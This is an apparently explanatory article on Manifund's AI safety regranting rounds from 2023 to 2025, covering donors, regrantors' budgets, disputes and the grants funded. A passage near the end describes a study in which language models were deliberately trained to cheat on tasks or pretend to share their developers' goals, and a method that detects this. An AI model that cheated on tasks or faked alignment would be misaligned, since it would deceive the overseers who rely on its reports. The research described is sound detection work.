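# Manifund's 2025 AI safety regranting round

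## How Manifund regranting works and how it ran in 2023 and 2024

Manifund is a small American charity that passes donors' money on to projects, mostly in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It does much of this through regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who decide which projects receive it. Each grant from a regrantor's budget is called a regrant. Manifund has run a round of AI safety regranting every year since 2023.

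Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. Manifold set up a nonprofit in 2022 so that its users could turn their play money into donations to real charities. In early 2023 Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, used the nonprofit to create a site for trading "impact certificates", which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a prize. Regranting began a few months later and used the same site, legal status and payment system. Manifund reported in its review of 2023 that at the end of the year it still had one full-time employee and about half of Chen's time. Almost all public information about the programme comes from Manifund's own posts like that one, so most assessments of the programme are Manifund's own.

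### The path of a grant

In 2023, AI safety researcher Ethan Perez was mentoring junior researchers from MATS, a training programme for the field, and their experiments were badly short of computing credit. He told Leopold Aschenbrenner, a regrantor, who gave $200,000 a couple of days later. Aschenbrenner explained in a public comment that he rated Perez very highly, thought the scholars were "probably pretty junior", and saw a lot of value in unblocking them quickly. Two months later, after seeing their progress and learning that they still lacked money, he gave another $200,000, bringing his total for the project to roughly his whole regranting budget.

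Manifund described the process in its 2023 launch post. A donor gives money to the charity, with the usual tax advantages, and then divides it among regrantors they choose. Regrantors never own the money. On Ryan Kidd's profile, for example, Manifund tells visitors that a gift to his regranting budget is "not withdrawable" and that he can only direct it to projects. A regrantor picks a recipient, usually after a conversation, and writes up the reasons. People who want funding can also post a proposal on the site, which a regrantor or an ordinary donor may fund.

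Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. If they approve it, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. No committee votes on the grant. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025 it advertised that money could reach a recipient's bank account less than one week after the recommendation, "when needed". Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% to cover its own costs.

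Anyone can see who gave each grant, who received it, how much it was, what it was for and why it was made. Manifund sends projects that need secrecy to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a committee-run fund that takes applications; the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants chiefly for the donor Jaan Tallinn; or Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Chen wanted to keep almost no information private, though he thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this policy would change within a year. One commenter on the launch post pointed out that it will put some people off applying, and that it affects people with rare names more, because anyone who searches for them will find the application, while someone called John Smith can apply almost anonymously.

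### What a regrantor may fund

Manifund places no official limit on which causes its grants can support. Registered charities and individuals qualify, and companies may qualify after extra checks. The limits on grants come mostly from American charity law. Manifund has reworded some of them over time, so quotations from different dates may differ.

Manifund's older rules barred donations to political campaigns and let it veto any grant for any reason, but it promised to "strongly defer" to regrantors' judgement. Regrantors could fund their own projects, subject to closer scrutiny. The rules on its site in March 2025, shortly before the 2025 round, kept the veto, but Manifund now expected only to "often defer". They also added a general restriction on lobbying. Regrantors could fund projects they advised or were otherwise involved in only "in certain circumstances", and those grants had to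 meet a higher standard. Regrantors generally could not pay their own salaries.

One regrant tested that last rule before the 2025 round began. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gave $250,000 from his budget to a CAIS project, an online publication about AI that launched as AI Frontiers with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. In a spring 2025 review of past grants in Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says*, the reviewer called this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. Donors who admire CAIS's work can give to it directly, so they need a regrantor only to find good work elsewhere. I think that argument is hard to refute, whatever the merits of the publication. Hendrycks disputed his grant's place among the review's weaker examples, noting that AI Frontiers was two weeks old, while an earlier grant of his with similar features had had time to prove itself.

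### The model Manifund copied

Regranting at this scale began with the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 it tried several ways of giving money away and, according to an early Manifund page, judged regranting the most promising. When FTX collapsed, many projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, lost a funder, and those that applied elsewhere faced long waits. Manifund presented its programme partly as a way to shorten those waits. Chen also had reason to like regranting, because Manifold's first investment round had started with an offer from a Future Fund regrantor.

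Manifund's program differed from the Future Fund's in several ways. It started with about $2m, whereas the Future Fund reported distributing about $100m in six months. Manifund published every grant. It also let any donor add to a regrantor's budget, because it thought people who wanted to give to long-term causes had no equivalent of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, to guide them. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors, but Manifund did not, because Chen suspected that the payments created bad incentives and preferred to launch first and decide on pay later.

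### The 2023 round

The first round began with a donor Manifund calls "D", to whom it was introduced in May 2023. D liked the Future Fund's system and wanted to put about $1.5m into a similar one that year. D chose five regrantors with strong credentials. Judging by Manifund's list of regrantors and the grants in its review, they were Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks, Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR AI, and Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, both of the AI company Anthropic.

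Manifund thought five regrantors were too few for a lively discussion or a wide range of grants, so it funded a second group itself, mainly from a general support grant from SFF. In this group, it deliberately took chances on people with little or no record of grantmaking. It called this "hits-based delegating", after hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the total spending. Several regrantors in the second group, including Kidd and Joel Becker, got their budgets by applying after the launch.

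| | Large budgets | Small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
| Budget each | up to about $400,000 | about $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4m | $400,000 |
| Source of money | the anonymous donor D | Manifund, mainly from an SFF grant |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Manifund's own score | 7/10 | 8/10 |

The budgets add up to more than the pools. Five budgets of $400,000 total $2m, against a pool of $1.4m, and eleven budgets of $50,000 total $550,000, against a pool of $400,000. Manifund has explained that it expected some people in the small group to drop out or stay inactive and planned the budgets accordingly. The same gap caused trouble in the large group.

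For most of the year, the main risk seemed to be that regrantors would not spend their money. A commenter on the launch post had warned of this, and Chen agreed that it was among his main worries, since grants were already coming more slowly than he had expected. The large regrantors were busy, and Manifund thought $400,000 was too little to make them spend much time looking for projects. They made fewer grants than the small regrantors and talked less with other regrantors. Hubinger was the exception. He made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget so that he could make more.

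In the last two weeks of December, Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave sent in a burst of recommendations that the pool could not fully cover. Manifund turned down two grants that it would have approved at another time, and apologised to the applicants for what it called "a pretty bad experience". It also concluded that the year's best projects had probably not all appeared in those two weeks. The regrantors could have found better ones earlier or funded the same ones sooner, but the expiry date on their budgets had encouraged them to wait.

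The small regrantors gave Manifund more of what it had hoped for. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who worked on biosecurity at the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, spent $41,700 of her budget on a proposal to the UK government about detecting pathogens and disinfecting air with ultraviolet light. The applicants faced an October deadline that a slower funder might well have missed. Becker had spotted the project but had a conflict of interest with the recipient, so he passed it to Kleinwaks instead of funding it himself. Becker and Renan Araujo, another regrantor, also started a small scholarship for people who are from China or have lived there to do AI safety research.

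The clearest disappointment was how little outside money went into the regrantors' budgets. Manifund had expected good grants to persuade other people to add to the budgets. About forty individuals gave $95,000 through the site that year, but nearly all of them picked particular projects. The size of a round therefore depended on what Manifund could raise from a few large sources, and Manifund named fundraising for regrantors as the programme's main constraint.

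At a review in September, D found the grants somewhat better than expected. Manifund also thought their quality was high, but conceded that it was badly placed to judge, since it had handed decisions to specialists because they knew more than it did. Its scores of seven and eight out of ten are therefore best read as ratings of how smoothly the programme ran. Manifund's criticisms of itself carry more weight. One was that regrantors and recipients mostly had little further contact after a grant was made, though this contact was supposed to be a strength of the model.

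### A complaint about favouritism

The sharpest public criticism in 2023 concerned the choice of regrantors. An anonymous commenter on the launch post objected that one of the $50,000 budgets had gone to the girlfriend of Manifold's founder. The commenter wrote that she was young and had no known record as a grantmaker, and that giving such privileges to friends seemed "kind of corrupt".

Chen replied under his own name and wrote that he had married her the previous month. He said he had consulted the charity's advisers and the blogger Scott Alexander, whose grant competition was the site's first use, before hiring her for six weeks to build the site. He later made the job full-time. He said they each had a $50,000 budget mainly so that the people building a tool for regrantors would know what it was like to use. He invited readers to judge the two grants she had recommended so far.

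The commenter found this "a bit more palatable" but still a little weird. Others in the thread thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have taught the same lessons. Chen disagreed because $10,000 pays one person for a month or two, so it amounts to a single grant. He was also inclined to dismiss arguments about appearances. His reply gives a good explanation of why he hired her but a weaker one of why the budget had to be that large. Any programme that lets a few organisers decide whom to trust with money will face this kind of question, but critics could at least check the grants, because all of them were published.

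### The 2024 round

Much less is public about 2024. D had been open to renewing in 2024, "pending other considerations", but no Manifund page appears to record whether D did so, who else gave, who held budgets that year or how large those budgets were. There seems to be no 2024 counterpart to the 2023 review.

Manifund's regrantors made about 185 regrants, worth roughly $3.1m, from 2023 through March 2025, before the 2025 round began in April. This is the best available estimate, calculated by subtracting the 2025 round ($2.0m and 146 regrants) from the total on Manifund's dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, as of July 2026 ($5.1m and 331 regrants). According to the 2023 review, regrantors gave roughly $1.9m that year. If Manifund counted the same way both times, they gave about $1.2m between January 2024 and March 2025.

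Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* gives another figure, $1.4m for a 2024 programme, but the entry is not a reliable source for 2024. An automated check on it found thirteen individual budgets and put their total at about $1.575m, but they add up to $1.75m. Manifund reports thirteen regrantors for 2025, so the entry may have the wrong year.

Individual grants give a partial picture. In January 2024, Hendrycks gave $190,000 for a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge in AI models, though that may have been the last of the 2023 money. Becker and Hubinger gave a total of $37,000 across 2023 and 2024 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, according to Manifund's spring 2025 review, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, which also covered Hendrycks's grant to CAIS. Kidd and Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, together gave $9,000 towards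 a 2024 survey of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy then noticed the proposal through a Manifund post and added $5,000.

Manifund was less happy with some larger grants from the end of this period. Aschenbrenner had given $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of AI systems, with almost no public detail. In February 2025, Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management and already had several funders. Chen saw the same pattern in these and the CAIS grant, with a single, extremely busy regrantor giving $100,000 or more to an established organisation that had plenty of money. He did not think this was always a bad sign, and he admitted that famous regrantors help Manifund raise funds. But for 2025 he wanted more regrantors, from more fields, with less money each.

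## Who gave the money and who directed it in 2025

When Manifund announced the new round in spring 2025, it had raised $2.25m so far and picked ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000 to give away. They were Neel Nanda, Lisa Thiergart, Lauren Mangla, Aidan O'Gara, Gavin Leech, Marius Hobbhahn, Thomas Larsen, Tamay Besiroglu, Richard Ngo and Joel Becker. The round's first regrants date from April. Manifund wanted quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to early-stage projects, and was still taking applications from people who wanted their own regranting budget.

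### How Manifund chose regrantors

Manifund called the choice of regrantors the most important one that it and its donors make. That seems right, since Manifund leaves it to the regrantors to judge which grants are good.

Manifund looked for regrantors with taste, meaning a record of spotting good people and projects before others did. It compared this skill to hiring and angel investing, and repeated the usual investing advice to back founders rather than ideas. It also hoped regrantors would spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. It thought managers might do better than researchers because managers get more leads through their jobs. It wanted the group as a whole to cover a range of places (the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, London, China), subjects, kinds of organisation and rival AI companies.

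Manifund mostly avoided giving budgets to people who already made grants for a living or had influence with rich donors. Those people could often get a good project funded anyway, so giving them a budget would make less difference.

O'Gara was an exception because he already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Manifund argued that Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000, so a separate budget would let him make small ones quickly and fund projects Longview might not want to endorse in public. It also suggested that grantmaking may improve with practice. These arguments are reasonable, but the round didn't test them. Manifund's dashboard shows no regrant from O'Gara, and by January 2026 he was no longer on its list of regrantors. Manifund does not seem to have said why. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a post about its 2026 plans, Manifund was still keen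 to invite grantmakers from Longview and Coefficient Giving.

Ngo turned out to fit the same rule poorly. In *My 2025 donations (so far)*, Ngo (2025) listed about $360,000 in gifts from his own money that year, nearly three times his Manifund budget. He also gave $100,000 of Manifund's money to one organisation and wrote that he had treated it as a boost to his own donations. Manifund could hardly have foreseen this from his past giving, since his 2025 donations were more than ten times larger than in any earlier year. He had just sold some of his shares in OpenAI, his former employer, for the first time.

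### The thirteen budgets

In January 2026, Manifund's regranting page listed thirteen people. Nine were in the original announcement, and the other four, Ethan Perez, Marcus Abramovitch, Ryan Kidd and Alexandra Bates, joined later.

| Regrantor | Work at the time | Budget | Earlier role at Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind, interpretability | $350,000 | Regrantor |
| Joel Becker | METR, which measures what AI systems can do | $200,000 | Regrantor |
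| Gavin Leech | Arb Research, a consultancy | $150,000 | Grantee |
| Richard Ngo | Independent researcher | $125,000 | – |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | $125,000 | Grantee |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Cryptocurrency fund manager | $100,000 | Regrantor |
| Alexandra Bates | Constellation, an AI safety research centre | $100,000 | – |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work | $100,000 | Grantee, through Epoch AI |
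| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming | $100,000 | Grantee, through Apollo |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS, the training programme | $100,000 | Regrantor and grantee |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario | $100,000 | – |
| Lauren Mangla | AI Futures Project, previously Constellation | $100,000 | – |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force, which works on security for AI systems | $100,000 | Grantee, through the research institute MIRI |

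The group was narrower than Manifund's criteria called for. It had one person each from Google DeepMind and Anthropic and nobody then at OpenAI. Judging by their affiliations, none of the thirteen worked for a Chinese institution or a Washington think tank. Manifund has since written that many of its past regrants leaned towards technical work and that it would like more people from policy and advocacy. Job changes have also put more of the group at the same organisations. Mangla joined Larsen's organisation during the round, and by the time of the 2026 post Becker was at Anthropic and Abramovitch at Mechanize.

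The group's membership seems to have settled by January. The same thirteen people were still at the top of Manifund's public list of users in November 2026. But several budgets kept growing, and some regrantors' profile pages include account histories that show how.

Most of the budgets that can be traced started at $100,000. In its fundraising post *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund proposed to run "a similar program" with starting budgets of that size and top-ups for regrantors who were making exciting grants. Leech's budget fits that description. A June 2025 version of Manifund's *Gavin Leech* page shows $89,500 left after $10,500 of grants that spring, so he must have started with $100,000 and received another $50,000 later. Nanda, the exception, started with $250,000 in early 2025, received $100,000 in the middle of the year and got about $27,000 more around the new year, according to the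 history on Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page.

Becker's budget grew the most. Manifund's *Joel Becker* page shows one deposit of $100,000 and two of $50,000, which make up the $200,000 in the January list. Another $150,000 arrived around April 2026, and at about the same time he granted almost exactly that amount to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney. The match suggests that Manifund raised his budget so that he could make that grant. If so, Manifund had more say in it than in an ordinary regrant, because it had to decide whether the grant deserved new money.

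Two smaller increases came in 2026. Bates had $125,000 by 20 March, according to a copy of the regranting page saved that day in Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program*. Kidd received another $75,000 that spring, according to the history on Manifund's *Ryan Kidd* page.

### Why the totals differ

Manifund has published several figures for the size of the round.

| What the figure measures | Date | Amount |
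|---|---|---|
| Money raised "so far" | Spring 2025 | $2.25m |
| The thirteen listed budgets, added up | January 2026 | $1.75m |
| Budget on the dashboard | July 2026 | $2.1m |
| Regrants on the dashboard | July 2026 | $2.0m |

Becker, Kidd, Nanda and Bates together received about $277,000 on top of their listed budgets, which explains most of the gap between $1.75m and $2.1m and brings the total to roughly $2.03m. Leech gave away about $17,000 more than his listed budget, so he probably received a top-up too. The rest could be money for other regrantors, or for Austin Chen of Manifund, who made about $90,000 of regrants in the round but isn't on the list. No public record confirms either explanation.

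The gap between the $2.25m raised and the $2.1m budget is harder to explain. O'Gara's share of at least $100,000 may have gone back to a donor or stayed with Manifund. Manifund also asks large donors for an extra 5%, which would be about $110,000 on this sum and would explain most of the gap if the $2.25m included it. But Manifund wrote in a draft of the announcement that it had raised the money "from donors to distribute to these regrantors", which suggests that the fee was separate. The gap may also be larger, because Manifund has not published a final fundraising total.

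Not all of the $2.0m in regrants came from 2025 budgets either. Kidd gave about $69,000 in April and May 2025, before his first deposit of the round arrived, so he must have been spending an older balance. Manifund apparently assigns regrants to a round by their date, regardless of which year's budget funded them. Thiergart and Besiroglu made no regrants. Manifund's later statement that "our pool of 13 regrantors gave away $2m" is therefore slightly imprecise, since eleven of the thirteen gave nearly all of it and Chen and two others gave the rest.

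### The donors and what they could choose

The main donors to the 2025 round remain unnamed. The announcement does not identify them, and the account histories of Nanda, Becker and Kidd attribute every large deposit to "Manifund Bank". Manifund's 2026 post *Why self-fund your regranting* describes the donors to the charity's past three rounds only as outsiders who are "less enmeshed in AI safety". According to the announcement, the donors were not excited to pay for things Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded.

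In 2025, Manifund sought donors who gave $50,000 or more a year from their earnings, worried about AI and did not want to spend much time studying the field. It offered them a "part-time program officer, as a service". A foundation would struggle to hire the experts best placed to choose grants, because they could be doing AI safety work themselves, but as regrantors they can keep their jobs and look for grant opportunities on the side.

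Donors could give to the whole programme and let Manifund divide the money, add to the budgets of regrantors they trusted, or nominate regrantors of their own. On its regranting page in March 2025, Manifund offered help with nominations to people giving a substantial amount, such as $50,000 or more. It also asked for an extra 5% as a "fiscal sponsorship fee", so a donor who put $100,000 into regranting would be asked for another $5,000. In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives and passes on money for a project that is not itself a charity. In return for the fee, Manifund promised to work closely with large donors to understand what they wanted from their giving.

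Donors often stay anonymous, and there is nothing improper about that. But their identities matter more here than in a fund with a single pot, because they may have influenced who received a budget and how large it was. Nanda's reasons for giving $60,000 to a blogging fellowship are public, but there is no public explanation of why his budget was the largest, at $350,000. Manifund may have admired his earlier grants, or a donor may have asked for the money to go to him. A donor may also have nominated some of the thirteen regrantors.

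Ordinary visitors to the site contributed very little to these budgets. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Becker received $1,200 through his profile page, Kidd received $1,000, and Nanda received only a couple of $1 tips. Nanda received $29,000 from two accounts later in 2026, after the round's last regrants. In 2023 Manifund was disappointed that small donors preferred to pick projects themselves, and that preference apparently did not change.

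### What changed from 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the anonymous donor D supplied most of the money and chose five of the sixteen regrantors. There is no public evidence on whether D gave again in 2025. The 2025 round had thirteen regrantors, with more even budgets than in 2023. Most had $100,000, whereas in 2023 the smaller budgets were $50,000 and the larger ones went up to $400,000. Chen had wanted more regrantors with less money each, but compared with 2023, the 2025 round only partly achieved this.

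The record for 2024 is incomplete, but the account histories show that Nanda and Kidd each received $250,000 that year. Kidd's budget rose from $50,000 in 2023 to $250,000 in 2024, then fell to $100,000 in 2025, before the top-ups of 2026. The thirteen budgets that Longterm Wiki lists for 2024 add up to the same total as the 2025 budgets, so that entry probably has the wrong year. Manifund says that Becker has been a regrantor in every year of the programme, but his account history shows no deposit from Manifund between 2023 and mid-2025.

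None of the five people who held large budgets in 2023 had one in 2025. The three regrantors who returned from 2023, Becker, Kidd and Abramovitch, had all been in the less experienced group, with $50,000 each. Becker had since moved into the field, joining METR's technical staff in 2025. The return of these three is decent evidence that small budgets can help Manifund find regrantors it wants to keep, though Manifund itself judges how well they did.

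Six of the thirteen regrantors had received Manifund money themselves or worked at an organisation that had. Manifund sees this as a strength, likening regrantors to founders who sell a company and then invest in the next generation, so that people who have been right before get more say over where money goes. Unlike those founders, however, regrantors risk a donor's money rather than their own. Manifund hopes to change this in part by asking some regrantors at AI companies to pay for a share of their own budgets in 2026.

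Choosing former grantees also keeps the money within a fairly small group of people. In 2024, Nanda and Kidd gave Leech $9,000 for his survey of AI safety research, and in 2025 all three had budgets in the same round.

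## What the 2025 round paid for

The July 2026 version of Manifund's public grant index lists 146 regrants for the 2025 round, worth $2.0m of a $2.1m budget. Eight projects received 56% of the money.

| Project | What it does | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | Tests of how well AI systems can hack | $150,000 | 1 |
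| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | Short research projects for people entering AI safety | $115,000 | 4 |
| Film on gradual disempowerment | A feature film about people slowly losing control to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest | Interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI | $97,000 | 4 |
| Acausal research | Work on how AI systems should treat agents they cannot affect | $80,000 | 3 |
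| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | Helps people start blogs about AI | $70,000 | 2 |

The index understates Lyptus's share because Joel Becker had already made two grants to its founder under other project names. Including those grants, he gave the small team about $223,000.

A few grants are missing from the index. Neel Nanda's Manifund page shows $1,500 for an interpretability workshop in 2025, and Marcus Abramovitch's shows $5,000 for a study of how cost-effective AI safety content is. The index's dates also seem to be when money was transferred, which could be long after a regrantor decided on the grant. In autumn 2025, Marius Hobbhahn explained a $10,000 grant to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, but the index dates it to June 2026.

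### A few large grants and many small ones

The regrants add up to $1.98m, and the median regrant is $6,250. These figures use exact amounts from several regrantors' profiles where possible, and otherwise the index, which rounds most amounts to the nearest $1,000.

Ten regrants of $50,000 or more account for $845,000, or 43% of the total, and the fourteen largest account for half. The 72 regrants of $5,000 or less add up to 9%. Manifund had announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and about 85 of the 146 regrants fell in that range. Six were larger and account for a third of the money, and the rest were smaller.

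Spending peaked in February 2026 at $372,000, nearly all of it in five regrants to Forethought. December 2025 accounted for about $206,000, a tenth of the round, whereas in 2023 spending was concentrated at the end of the calendar year.

| Regrantor | Regrants | Total | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $448,000 | Forethought, $200,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $350,000 | Lyptus Research, $150,000 |
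| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $213,000 | Luthien, $20,000 |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | The film, $97,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | Apart Research, $100,000 |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | Forethought, $100,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | Forethought and Lightcone, $50,000 each |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | Acausal research and a world-models project, $40,000 each |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | Lightcone, $50,000 |
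| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $94,000 | Research on weapons knowledge in AI models, $24,000 |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $91,000 | Three projects, $10,000 each |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | Lightcone, $25,000 |

Nanda and Becker together gave 40% of the money. Nanda gave about $71,000 more than Manifund deposited for him during the round, so he must have spent money left over from 2024. The table leaves out Thiergart, Besiroglu and O'Gara, who made no regrants, and Nuño Sempere and Isaak Freeman, who were not on the 2025 list of regrantors and made three grants totaling $200.

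The regrantors spent their budgets very differently. Perez made two grants, and 91% of his money went to Forethought. Kidd made 38, including eight for travel and conference costs totaling about $11,000. One of these paid $502 to bring a researcher from China to a conference on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

Hobbhahn wrote on his profile that he meant to make grants of $1,000 to $20,000 and spend less than five minutes on each. He seems to have followed this plan. He gave $3,000 to one project after reading only its public page and without checking the person running it. For another project, he gave a software developer $10,000 as a trial, then another $10,000 after a good first month.

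### Where the money went by type of work

The index doesn't divide the 2025 grants by type. The table below sorts each one by what the project mainly set out to produce.

| Type of work | Regrants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research and research software | 56 | $653,000 | 33% |
| Strategy and governance | 15 | $487,000 | 25% |
| Field-building and infrastructure | 30 | $419,000 | 21% |
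| Media and public outreach | 24 | $332,000 | 17% |
| Projects not about AI | 21 | $87,000 | 4% |

Several projects could fit other categories. AI Digest counts as media because it makes explainers for the public, but Becker, who gave $72,000 of its $97,000, valued it as a way to test AI systems outside the usual benchmarks. Counting it as technical research would raise that category to 38% and cut media to 12%. The acausal research counts as strategy, though it could also count as theoretical research. Becker's $32,000 "career transition" grant to the founder of Lyptus counts as technical because it helped pay for a published study, while another $38,000 he gave for "general career support" counts as field-building. A project to make AI systems care about animals counts as technical. For a few small projects, only a title was available.

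About a third of the money for **technical research** went to Lyptus and its founder. Much of the rest paid for software that other researchers use. Five grants totaling about $70,000 supported Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models, and the tests built on it.

Abramovitch put the last $24,000 of his balance into a project to confine a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to one removable part. He decided after a 45-minute call with the researcher.

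Larsen gave $40,000 to a far more speculative project on building AI around a separate model of the world that people could understand. Larsen thought it probably wouldn't matter in the end, but called it cheap, "big if true" and hard for most funders to assess.

Three quarters of the strategy and governance money went to Forethought, and most of the rest went to the acausal research, which concerns agents that cannot affect one another but still take account of each other's likely choices. Larsen thought the work was fairly likely to make no progress, and that any progress might do harm, but he trusted the team. He first wrote that Open Philanthropy didn't fund such work, then corrected himself to say that only its main donor, Good Ventures, had ruled it out and other donors might still fund it.

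That left about $42,000, or 2% of the round, for everything else in governance, including forecasting and a campaign for a US-China treaty. According to his profile, Larsen wanted to fund early-career governance people and think tanks, but none of his five grants went to either.

Lightcone and Apart received most of the field-building money. Mangla and Larsen both argued that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual funders. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which had worked with Lightcone, and both disclosed this. Mangla admitted on her Manifund profile that the relationship had probably influenced her $50,000 grant. Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, although it was not the kind of project he had planned to fund and he thought large institutions should be paying for its venue.

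Ngo gave Apart Research $100,000 because he thought hands-on experiments were probably the best form of outreach for AI safety. Apart had said its funding would run out in June 2025. It also told donors that its head would chair the board and serve as interim chief executive until it found a replacement, while building a for-profit sister organisation.

The media grants drew the round's liveliest public disagreement. Nanda, Chen and Kidd gave $11,000 to a TikTok channel about AI safety. Abramovitch objected that its creator wanted about $100,000 a year to post short clips, and estimated that students or people in cheaper countries could do the work for a quarter of that or less. Hobbhahn had better evidence than most for his grant to Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. Several of these journalists had interviewed him, and he found them better prepared and more accurate than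 their senior colleagues.

Chen made most of the grants outside AI, for causes such as organ donation and animal welfare, but the largest was Abramovitch's $20,000 for a YouTube channel on progress studies, which looks at what drives scientific and economic progress. He acknowledged that the channel would take its creator away from a successful series of AI safety videos. Abramovitch also gave $20,000 to the project on AI and animals, and disclosed that he sat on its board and had helped write its application.

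### Four grants in detail

Forethought had raised $5.2m in the twelve months before it asked regrantors for money, and both Longview and Coefficient Giving had recommended it to donors. The philosopher Will MacAskill is one of its leaders. In its first year it published more than twenty papers, on subjects such as how a small group might use AI to seize power. It planned to hire at least three more researchers and said extra money would let it hire beyond that, run fellowships and turn its ideas into policy.

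Nanda had asked Forethought to apply, and gave $200,000 because he valued its thinking about what the world should do as AI advances. Perez gave $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research. Bates wrote on Manifund that Forethought seemed "at least somewhat funding constrained" and would do more with more money. Mangla and Kidd added $15,000 between them. The $365,000 was about 7% of what Forethought had raised in the previous year. It went towards general growth, so it would be hard to trace any particular result to the grant money.

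Becker made two grants to Sean Peters, the founder of Lyptus, who had spent twelve years as a software engineer and team leader in other fields. The first was $32,000 to move into AI safety, and the second was $41,000 for research on hacking. Peters reported in Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* that this $73,000 had produced a study published in April 2026. The study used a method from METR, Becker's employer, that rates AI systems by how long human experts need for the tasks the systems can complete. Ten security professionals took part. Lyptus shelved a second line of research that the money was also meant to cover.

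By then the group had run out of money and Peters had spent some of his own. He asked for $100,000 to keep three people working for two months while Lyptus registered as a charity. Half would go on staff costs and $20,000 on back pay for Peters.

Becker recommended the full amount. He called Peters "among the very most competent people building on top of METR work" and thought the study compared well with similar work by the UK's AI Security Institute. But he considered it a serious weakness that the newest models could probably complete all of its tasks. He wanted harder tasks and more use of AI in the research, though after talking to a colleague he became less sure that the harder tasks should be about hacking.

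He also told Peters to ask for more, and suggested starting at $500,000. Peters drafted two six-month plans, one costing $300,000 and the other $600,000. The larger one would pit AI systems against professional hackers hired to attack real, consenting companies. Becker added $50,000, all he had left, and approached other funders. Lyptus therefore got $150,000, half the cost of the smaller plan. The earlier grants funded the published study, so it is little evidence of what the $150,000 achieved.

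Leech's largest grant was riskier. It went to *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment*, for which film director Petr Salaba asked for $100,000 to $200,000. The money would pay for a draft script, a test video and plans for production and publicity by the end of 2025. The film would be about people handing over more and more of culture, the economy and politics to AI, and one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment would help write it. Making the film would cost another $2m, and promoting and distributing it $3m to $5m. Salaba hoped to release it in the third quarter of 2026.

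Leech disclosed that he had worked with Salaba on a podcast, and he admired Salaba's AI-generated art. Drawing on that experience, he supported Salaba's claim that AI could make production more than ten times cheaper. He considered the schedule "crazy fast but doable" but worried that distribution deals would delay the film or that other films would reach the subject first. He initially wrote that he had no money left to cover the project's minimum funding, but he covered it about a month later, apparently after Manifund topped up his budget.

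Chen gave only $2,500, partly because the full film would be expensive and this money would pay only for an early demonstration. He also asked who would keep any profits. Salaba expected to put them back into charitable work but had not settled the details. In early 2026, after Salaba's planned finish date for the first stage, the project page still had no progress report.

The smallest of the four grants, which has the clearest result, went to Florian Dietz, an independent researcher, for a method called Split Personality Training. In May 2025, Hobbhahn gave $2,000 and Chen gave $1,000. Hobbhahn had discussed the idea with Dietz at a MATS event and liked it, but he kept the grant small because he had no evidence of how quickly Dietz could carry it out. Dietz wrote that he could now afford to start, but would have to work in his free time.

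The method trains a language model to have a second, honest personality, which stays off while the model works on a task, then switches on to review what the model did. A later funding request, Manifund's *Getting split personality training ready for deployment*, explains that the honest personality can use the model's internal state from the task, so it may reveal things the model knew but never wrote down.

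In his final report on Manifund, Dietz wrote that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted the work for 2026. He tested the method on models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits, such as cheating on tasks or pretending to share their developers' goals. The method detected these habits with 96% accuracy, compared with 0% for the baseline. Most of the $3,000 went on generating training data. Few grants in the round have produced so much published evidence for so little money, though the full cost was higher because Dietz contributed his own time.

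## How well the grants fit the case for regranting

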